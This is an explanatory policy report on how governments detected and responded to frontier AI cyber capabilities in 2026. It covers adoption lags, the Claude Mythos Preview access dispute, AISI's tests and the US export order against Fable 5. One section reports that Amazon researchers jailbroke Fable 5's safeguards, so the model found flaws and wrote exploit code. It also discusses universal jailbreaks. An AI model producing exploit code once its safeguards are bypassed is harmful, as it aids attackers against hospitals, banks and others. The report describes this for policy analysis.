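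Some firms cut staff before they adopt AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 2% had made large staff reductions because of AI they had put to use, while 21% had made large reductions in anticipation of it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many executives believe misleading stories about AI. They may well be right, but the employees still lost their jobs, long before their firms had reorganised. A labour minister who waits for adoption to finish, or for layoff notices that mention AI, will therefore detect these job losses late.

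### Governments as users of AI

The United States publishes unusually detailed records of how its government uses AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses that 41 federal agencies reported for 2025, five times as many as in 2023. Agencies describe their own uses and the reporting guidance has changed, so some of the growth reflects differences in reporting rather than greater use. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of the total, while 11 small ones reported 60 uses between them. Among projects whose stage was reported, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage.

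Budgeting and staffing both slow the federal government's adoption of AI. Budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year does, so an agency has to guess what AI will be able to do by the time the money arrives. If open-weight models trail closed ones by the gap that AISI measured for hacking, they could match today's best closed models, and then those models' successors, before the agency has spent any of that money. Between the start of 2025 and the Brookings study in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

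The federal government is slow to adopt AI, but where agencies have moved ahead, their safeguards have not kept up. Agencies must document tests, monitoring and appeals for every "high-impact" use, meaning one where AI provides the principal basis for an important decision. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lack some of this information.

The Pentagon nevertheless moved to speed up adoption in January 2026, when it ordered the latest AI models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release. In the essay *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, sees the order as a sign of a wider fear that democracies will fall behind governments that need no debate or procurement rules. Enow recommends that elected representatives set limits beforehand and let expert bodies make quick decisions within them, much as the prepared government did in the hospital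 example. Enow also warns against envying speed for its own sake, citing China's COVID-tracking apps, which produced false positives that trapped millions of people in lockdowns.

The 30-day target applies only to access. A general's staff may have the newest model on day 30 and still plan operations as before. The target also leaves at most 30 days for assessment, unless the testers have pre-release access. The target is a weak test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they leave military AI out of their analysis.

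In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that a state that adopts AI slowly may lose the ability to oversee it. Companies that use AI well gain money and experience, which help them use the next models better. Regulators without similar tools then understand less of what these companies are doing and have to rely on them more. Even a constant delay in adoption becomes more serious if progress accelerates, because AI then improves more in the same number of months.

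Vaintrob also worries that a government slow to adopt AI might rush after a crisis, cutting corners on testing and security just when the models had become more dangerous to deploy carelessly. The government would have few experienced staff and, with fewer suppliers to choose from, less bargaining power. Vaintrob recommends steady adoption now, and emergency teams of AI experts that the government could call in at short notice. Safeguards should be easy to follow, because agencies under pressure will drop the burdensome ones. The missing paperwork that Brookings found suggests that agencies neglect such safeguards even without a crisis.

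There is more evidence that governments adopt AI slowly than that slow adoption weakens their oversight of it. Vaintrob notes that private job advertisements are four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, but this does not show that slow adoption is causing regulators to fail. Oversight may not need the whole government to modernise. A small testing institute can detect and assess a dangerous capability even if other public bodies, such as the pensions office, still run on old software. Those bodies become important when every public body has to repair its systems. Hasty adoption can also endanger oversight, as Vaintrob acknowledges, because officials may come to depend on systems whose behaviour a supplier controls.

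### Harms that need only a few users

Attackers do not have to wait for the average firm to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to Thompson. They base their argument about misuse instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

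Some history supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and although anyone could download them, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were rough. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines. Schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

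Because of the open-weight gap, Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on access to cause only a short delay. Making the restrictions last would require increasingly intrusive controls on what people may publish. They would rather fund resilience, including rewards for people who report flaws and security testing for organisations that cannot afford their own. They see some value in voluntary testing before release because it could give defenders time to prepare.

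This advice is sensible, but it depends on the same institutions whose slowness was supposed to be reassuring. A hospital has to find the money, train or hire someone, and install the repairs without interrupting care, while an attacker has to do none of this. For cyberattacks, slow adoption lengthens the response time without lengthening the decision window. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that the American federal government is good at the coordination that resilience needs. A delay of a few months is therefore worth having if defenders use it, and in the hospital example it would have been enough to complete the repairs.

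Biological attacks are a partial exception. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a downloaded model doesn't provide. Governments can act on each of these, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and can start before any model makes an attack easier. These physical steps give governments more time than they have against hackers, although here too a few attackers would be enough to cause serious harm.

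The normal-technology argument holds best for decisions that become urgent only once AI is widely used, such as how to change school curricula, retrain workers or license AI for medical diagnosis. Officials can usually watch adoption and correct their rules as they go, though young people who cannot find a first job need help sooner. Even if adoption is slow, a government has no extra time to test a model before release or to secure a hospital network. A ministry buying AI for its own offices can usually start with small projects and contracts that are easy to leave, if it starts before a crisis forces it to hurry.

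## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: which governments learned what, and when

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it thought too good at hacking to release to the public. Within a week, finance officials in the United States, Canada and Britain were holding urgent talks about the model, although few could test it. Most governments still had no access two months later.

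### The announcement and the first warnings

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Developers had fixed that flaw, but according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, more than 99% of the flaws were still open on the day of the announcement.

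Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon, perhaps including some who would release it carelessly, and it wanted defenders to fix their software first. It therefore limited the model to members of Project Glasswing. These were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It would not release such models more widely until safeguards could block their most dangerous outputs.

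Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by then. The public had known it existed since late March, when Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement publicly accessible. American officials knew more because Anthropic had briefed the country's cyber defence agency and its centre for testing AI models before the release, though no law required the company to do so.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those invited. Many were already in Washington for another event, which helps explain how the meeting was arranged so quickly. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan,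 the only bank among the launch partners, could not attend.

That Friday, Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement had mentioned discussions with officials but no such agreement. With or without one, the government was relying on the company's consent to delay the release.

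The Federal Reserve warned banks about the model without having access to it. CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported that the Fed then went without access for at least three months, while banks that had the model started repairing their systems.

On Friday 10 April, three days after the United States acted, a Canadian group that brings together the Bank of Canada, the finance department and the major banks discussed the model. Government officials were due to meet Anthropic on the evening of Monday 13 April, and Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, was due to meet the company the next day (Karadeglija 2026, *Canadian banks, regulators discussed Mythos AI, minister to meet with Anthropic*).

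### Britain's test and the spring meetings

Until 13 April, almost all the public evidence came from Anthropic. That day Britain's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on short expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

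AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences, because the simulated network, like those in its later test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, had no defenders. Mythos Preview also failed on a second simulated network, that of an industrial site. A month later, on 13 May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

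Within two days of the first results, two British ministers used them in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April. They asked every company to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified in basic security and sign up for a free government warning service. They also wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier estimate of eight. That claim was looser than the research behind it, AISI's February estimate that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but AISI did not know whether a faster one had begun.

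The ministers also pointed out that Anthropic was not alone. OpenAI had expanded its own restricted-access programme on 14 April, and that week it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer limits on security work, for vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

Finance ministers and central bankers were in Washington at the time for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Mythos dominated their discussions, though they had expected to talk about war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that no framework existed for governing such models. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said his agency was "now contemplating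 what is the right answer". Several European regulators complained that they had not been kept informed.

British banks did not have the model yet either. On 16 April an Anthropic executive said they would get it within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that a group convened by the Bank of England met on 22 April and called the industry "prepared". If the banks received the model on schedule, they had had access for a few days at most, so the group can hardly have based that judgment on much testing of the banks' systems.

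### The wait for access

Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board's member finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses that Mythos had found. The board coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies, and its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, had requested the briefing. Reuters' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026) reported the plan on 18 May, 41 days after the announcement. Such a briefing is useful, but the information still comes from the developer.

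The European Commission was in contact with Anthropic by 17 April. On 11 May its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that officials had met the company four or five times but had not yet discussed access, according to Statement's *Brussels Negotiates AI Access with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, had volunteered its latest cyber model. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to ask for Mythos in San Francisco on 28 May. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

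The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. Washington also temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June. The Commission confirmed in The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 10 September. Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September.

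Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that on 3 June the American government, Britain's AISI and the members of Project Glasswing had access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the EU had been offered it. OpenAI had given the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber and offered that model to defenders whose identity it had checked. Most other governments and central banks were excluded. By the paper's account, these included Japan and Kenya, though both belong to the same network for sharing information on AI risks as Britain and the EU.

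| Government | First known contact with Anthropic about the model | First warning to firms or meeting with banks | Own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Before 7 April | 7 April (same day) | Some agencies had access by 3 June, but not the Federal Reserve |
| Britain | By 13 April (6 days) | 15 April (8 days) | By 13 April (6 days) |
| Canada | 13 April, as planned (6 days) | 10 April (3 days) | Still excluded on 3 June |
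| European Union | By 17 April (10 days) | Banking authority still considering its response in mid-April | 10 September (156 days), on Mythos 5 |

AISI published its results on 13 April, so every government had some independent information after six days. Canada and the EU learned at no cost how the model performed on a simulated network, but they could not learn from the results how it would perform on their own networks.

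In the terms of the hospital example, one government's publication shortened detection and assessment for all the others. But a ministry that wanted to use the model to find its own flaws had to wait for access, which used up much of the time available for repairs. PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic’s Mythos Exposes Security Gaps* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 5 May that companies had six to 12 months to repair their software. If they had six months, ENISA had eight weeks left when its testing became public.

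### Why Britain could test the model

Britain set up AISI in 2023 and over three years built it into a body that developers found useful. It has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By April it had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* argues that Europe lacked a counterpart at the same technical level. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was discussing Mythos with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model.

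The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, so headcount does not explain the difference. It had struggled to hire specialists, though, because its pay scales were rigid and recruitment took months. AISI could pay above the usual government rates and also had a working relationship with Anthropic. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that by September 2025 the company had given government researchers models at several stages of development and internal security information, and had changed its defences in response to what they found.

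Britain's good testers made it an attractive partner but did not entitle it to test the next model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI beforehand, though comparable American organisations had received it. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The British government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month.

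ENISA's experience also suggests that technical skill is only part of the explanation. The agency received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release but waited more than three months for a Mythos model that Anthropic had already offered. The difference lay in the developers and their terms.

### Was the danger overstated?

Anthropic had commercial reasons to make its model sound formidable. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the company was good at "scaring people" when it launched products, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026). The security specialist Bruce Schneier warned against overstating the immediate threat because earlier tools had raised similar alarms, according to The Record. By 1 June, Reuters judged that the first fears "now seem overstated".

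Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. The evidence for a jump in exploiting them is good. Mythos Preview was an estimated seven months ahead of the trend. The range is wide, from three to 13 months, but even three months is a real lead. Some people had concluded that GPT-5.5 was just as capable because they compared it with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

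The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing had paid for an enormous amount of searching, though, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The security company AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase examples. (It is easier to recognise a flaw in a short passage of code than to find it in a large program.)

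The sceptics' strongest example is curl, a code library whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview worked at a more advanced level than those tools.

curl is one of the most closely inspected programs in the world, so it says little about a hospital's billing system or a bank's 30-year-old ledger. The sceptics' evidence also has an awkward implication. If older and cheaper models could already find serious flaws, then defenders had even less time than Anthropic suggested, and restricting one model would do less to protect them. OpenAI's progress points the same way. Digital Watch passed on reports in April that OpenAI was about six months behind in offensive cyber ability, yet GPT-5.5 came out later that month and was close to the early version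 of Mythos Preview.

AISI's results are the best evidence against the charge that Anthropic's claims about the model were marketing, because the institute had no commercial interest in it. They show that the model could take over a poorly defended network without human help. The claim that alarmed finance ministers in Washington was broader, and nobody outside Anthropic had shown that the model could take over a well-run bank's network.

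### Nagel's case for equal access

Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, told a conference in Rome on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have the technology because unequal access would distort competition. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misuse. American banks with access were soon fixing flaws in days instead of weeks, while a bank in Frankfurt could not run the same search for flaws.

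This matters less for widely used software, since a repair to Windows or Linux protects a German bank as well as an American one once it installs the update. Nagel's argument is strongest for the old programs of their own that large banks also run, which no outside company will check for flaws on their behalf.

The case for restriction was strongest in the first weeks, when almost none of the flaws had a fix. Each new user increased the chance that the model or its findings would leak, and Anthropic's own slip in March had shown how easily that happens. For those without access, the company published security recommendations and sold a separate scanning tool, Claude Security, to a wider set of customers, according to The Star's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). These reasons justify a short list of users but do not explain why the launch partners were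 all American, when a few foreign central banks and cyber agencies would have added little to the risk.

### What ministers could decide without the model

Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, was able to warn banks and insurers using public evidence. On 29 April, 22 days after Claude Mythos Preview was announced, it told their senior technology and risk officers by email that such models "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". Reuters later obtained the email through a freedom-of-information request (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*).

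The accompanying bulletin, OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists AISI's evaluation among its references. The bulletin suggests that banks install fixes faster, keep an up-to-date list of the systems they depend on, divide their networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, and test their backups. It also warns that frequent updates can themselves cause outages. Banks could do all of this without Mythos. But the bulletin only tells them what they "can consider" under existing guidelines, so it probably doesn't count as a substantive response by Liu's test.

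In May, the Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks so that the banks' staff could concentrate on repairs, according to The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*. Any supervisor could have done the same without seeing the model, though it would have meant checking banks less closely for a while.

Ministers without access could not tell which of their systems Mythos would break into, so they had to rank repairs by general signs of weakness, such as old software and direct exposure to the internet. They also had little basis for permanent rules on releasing such models. At the spring meetings Bailey described much the same dilemma as Collingridge and added that rules made too early could distort the technology. Ministers did not face this problem with faster repairs, tested backups or a request to the developers for access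 to their next model, because these steps would have been worthwhile even if Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do.

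## The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In April 2026 the American government relied on Anthropic's consent to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but two months later it used a legal order. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic had switched them off for all users, including Americans. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

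### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and if a user asked it about hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, was supposed to answer instead. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme by June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

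The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had to suspend access for foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and its own foreign staff. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, though its other models stayed available.

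Anthropic executives met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June, and Lutnick joined part of the talks remotely from the G7 summit in France. They reached no agreement, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing the company to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them American. He lifted the remaining restrictions the following Tuesday.

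| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | General public | Members of Project Glasswing |
| 12 June | Commerce issues the order and Anthropic disables both models | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some users of Mythos 5 | None | Approved American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order | General public, from 1 July | Approved American organisations, while Anthropic negotiates access for others |

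The withdrawal came with conditions. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the department could restore the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

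Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further promises. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company will give government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards, and its engineers will work alongside them. An executive order of 2 June had only invited companies to offer early access. By the end of the month, one of the leading developers had committed to it, and the government had shown it had a way to punish the company for breaking that commitment.

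### Why one letter was enough

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls. It can restrict a product by writing a public rule, which takes time because the bureau may have to invite comments first. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that imposes a licence requirement on a certain kind of export, effective immediately.

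BIS has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Its order to Anthropic was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes.

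The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that a letter imposing a licence requirement does not need their approval. S&P Global (2026) reported that this letter went through no interagency review. Commerce could therefore act without a vote or consultation, and only one company had to comply, under threat of financial penalties.

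The order's legal basis was weaker than its speed might suggest. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions in the letter. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The government had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter also failed to explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

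It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which is how the order could apply to a foreigner living in California. But Fable 5 customers receive only answers to their questions, not the model's weights. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.

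The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review, this argument would probably fail, because the rules on releases to foreigners exempt finished programs even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they help someone carry out a cyberattack, but that argument would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking all foreign use.

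In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. The bill was still pending at the end of June, by which time Commerce had already used that authority and withdrawn its order. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before the withdrawal. An executive with broad existing powers can act before the legislature decides whether those powers cover the action, and can end the action before a court is likely to rule.

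This speed was possible only because Fable 5 is a closed model that runs on computers its developer controls. A letter could not have switched off an open-weight model.

The use of export law also determined who lost access. American officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether and had not set out to target Britain or Europe. Export law was a quick way to force a withdrawal, but it restricts users by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone is dangerous. Read literally, the order would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 but blocked a security engineer at a British hospital.

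### The evidence for the order

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The jailbroken model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model and had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. President Trump's description does not fit Sacks's account well. A week after the order,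 he said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not consider the company a security threat, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

Anthropic then checked whether older models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* points out that Kimi K2.7 was freely available. If Anthropic's tests are right, the decision window for restricting this ability had closed before the order arrived.

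But the government also had reason to worry about what the jailbreak might lead to. The safeguards were meant to contain the same hacking ability that Mythos 5 had. If Amazon's researchers could get past them in a small way, someone else might get much further. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

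Nobody had found one by 30 June. Before the release, Anthropic, the American government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic had also set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small failure would usually let through only those requests. Anthropic says this is all Amazon's technique achieved.

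The Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original safeguards and an improved version, and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The improved version blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

CAISI's finding is awkward for the department. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that such evaluations were CAISI's job. If CAISI already thought well of the original safeguards on 12 June, the department overrode its own testers or had evidence it has not disclosed. If CAISI reached its view later, the department acted before the assessment was complete. Acting first can be reasonable in an emergency, but the assessment should follow quickly and the government should be ready to reverse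 the order.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these happened. The department did not publish the order or its reasons, and the letter became public only because Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. When the dispute ended, neither side released Amazon's report or CAISI's results. Much of the record comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Even the independent database Digital Policy Alert relies on the company's two announcements for the order's start and end.

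An article in War on the Rocks argues that unverified corporate claims can decide public matters when there is no permanent institution to check them. It says such an institution should check Anthropic's claims about its safeguards as carefully as any rival's. In September, organisations on the left and right were still asking the administration to publish its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

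Secrecy also made it easier to suspect a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over limits on military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. Commerce reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other companies' models. But Anthropic was not officials' only concern. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to approved partners at the government's request, though it did not receive an order as Anthropic had.

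An official gave Axios another reason for the suspension, saying the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Buying time for that work would have been sensible, but the reported settlement terms cover Anthropic's safeguards and promises and do not mention strengthening government systems.

The order also took the models away from people who were using them for defence. More than 170 technology executives warned of this in an open letter, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). On the public evidence, keeping Fable 5 from everyone for more than two weeks was much harder to justify than a pause of a few days while CAISI checked Amazon's report, which would have been easy to defend, because a free model could do the same things.

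### How allied governments reacted

Allied governments had no say in the order. It took away the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered the EU days earlier (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but the order applied to foreign safety institutes too.

The European Commission responded cautiously, saying on Sunday 14 June that it was assessing the practical implications, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. Euronews (2026) reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters the new models had significant benefits, including for cyber-defence, but also raised serious security concerns.

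The reaction in France was much sharper. The next day, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) argued that a government could no longer treat a foreign "kill switch" as hypothetical. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. President Emmanuel Macron warned the Americans that nobody would buy their models if Washington could switch them off overnight.

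Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did not blame Washington. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" and fail to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

The immediate damage was smaller than some politicians suggested. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Any that used it had, but the model had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have reorganised their work around it. Customers could also go back to Opus 4.8, which many had used the week before. A similar order against a model that a health service had relied on for two years would do far more harm.

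The phrase "kill switch" can also suggest that the United States meant to put pressure on Europe. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues against that reading in *The Anthropic episode*, because the order may have reflected a genuine security concern, even if it was misguided or disproportionate. American customers also lost access, which supports this view. But a government planning for the next cut-off has to consider what Washington can do as well as what it intended this time.

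### The British request and the "trusted partners" idea

Several outlets reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for a British exemption. City AM and The Next Web relied on The Telegraph, whose unnamed source said there was "zero chance" of an exemption. DW reported separately on 19 June that Britain had asked and the United States had refused. The request is well reported, but the public evidence for the refusal is weaker than the headlines suggested. No British exemption appeared. Officials had indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone, and they did so for Fable 5.

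The evidence is better for a wider proposal at the G7 summit, which opened in Evian on 15 June. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomatic sources who said leaders were discussing exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Several delegates had raised the idea with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner. The partners could be countries or companies. The difference matters because a scheme for companies might admit a large German bank but leave out the German cyber agency that has to warn everyone else.

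Macron led talks on the idea on 17 June, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the leaders that day. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that shared access would benefit both sides because European and American financial systems are interconnected. Access still depended on Washington, but Macron said afterwards that he expected progress within weeks. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

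Nine days later, Lutnick used the same phrase, "trusted partners", in his second letter to describe a list of American organisations. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 even though the French government could not.

Withdrawing the order did not immediately solve this problem. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the American government to extend access to its foreign partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency still lacked access to the newer Mythos 5.1 when it finally began its tests in September, The Next Web reported. In a written answer, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a British minister told MPs that G7 foreign ministers had again discussed AI risks and international approaches to governance in November. The minister mentioned no agreement on access.

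### No time to decide

The United States made and carried out its decision within three days of the models' release. Allies that wanted to keep their access had no time to decide, because losing the models was their first reliable sign of the order. A faster cabinet or a better testing institute could not have helped. Carney and Macron could react only after the order had taken effect, and their best remaining option was to persuade the US government.

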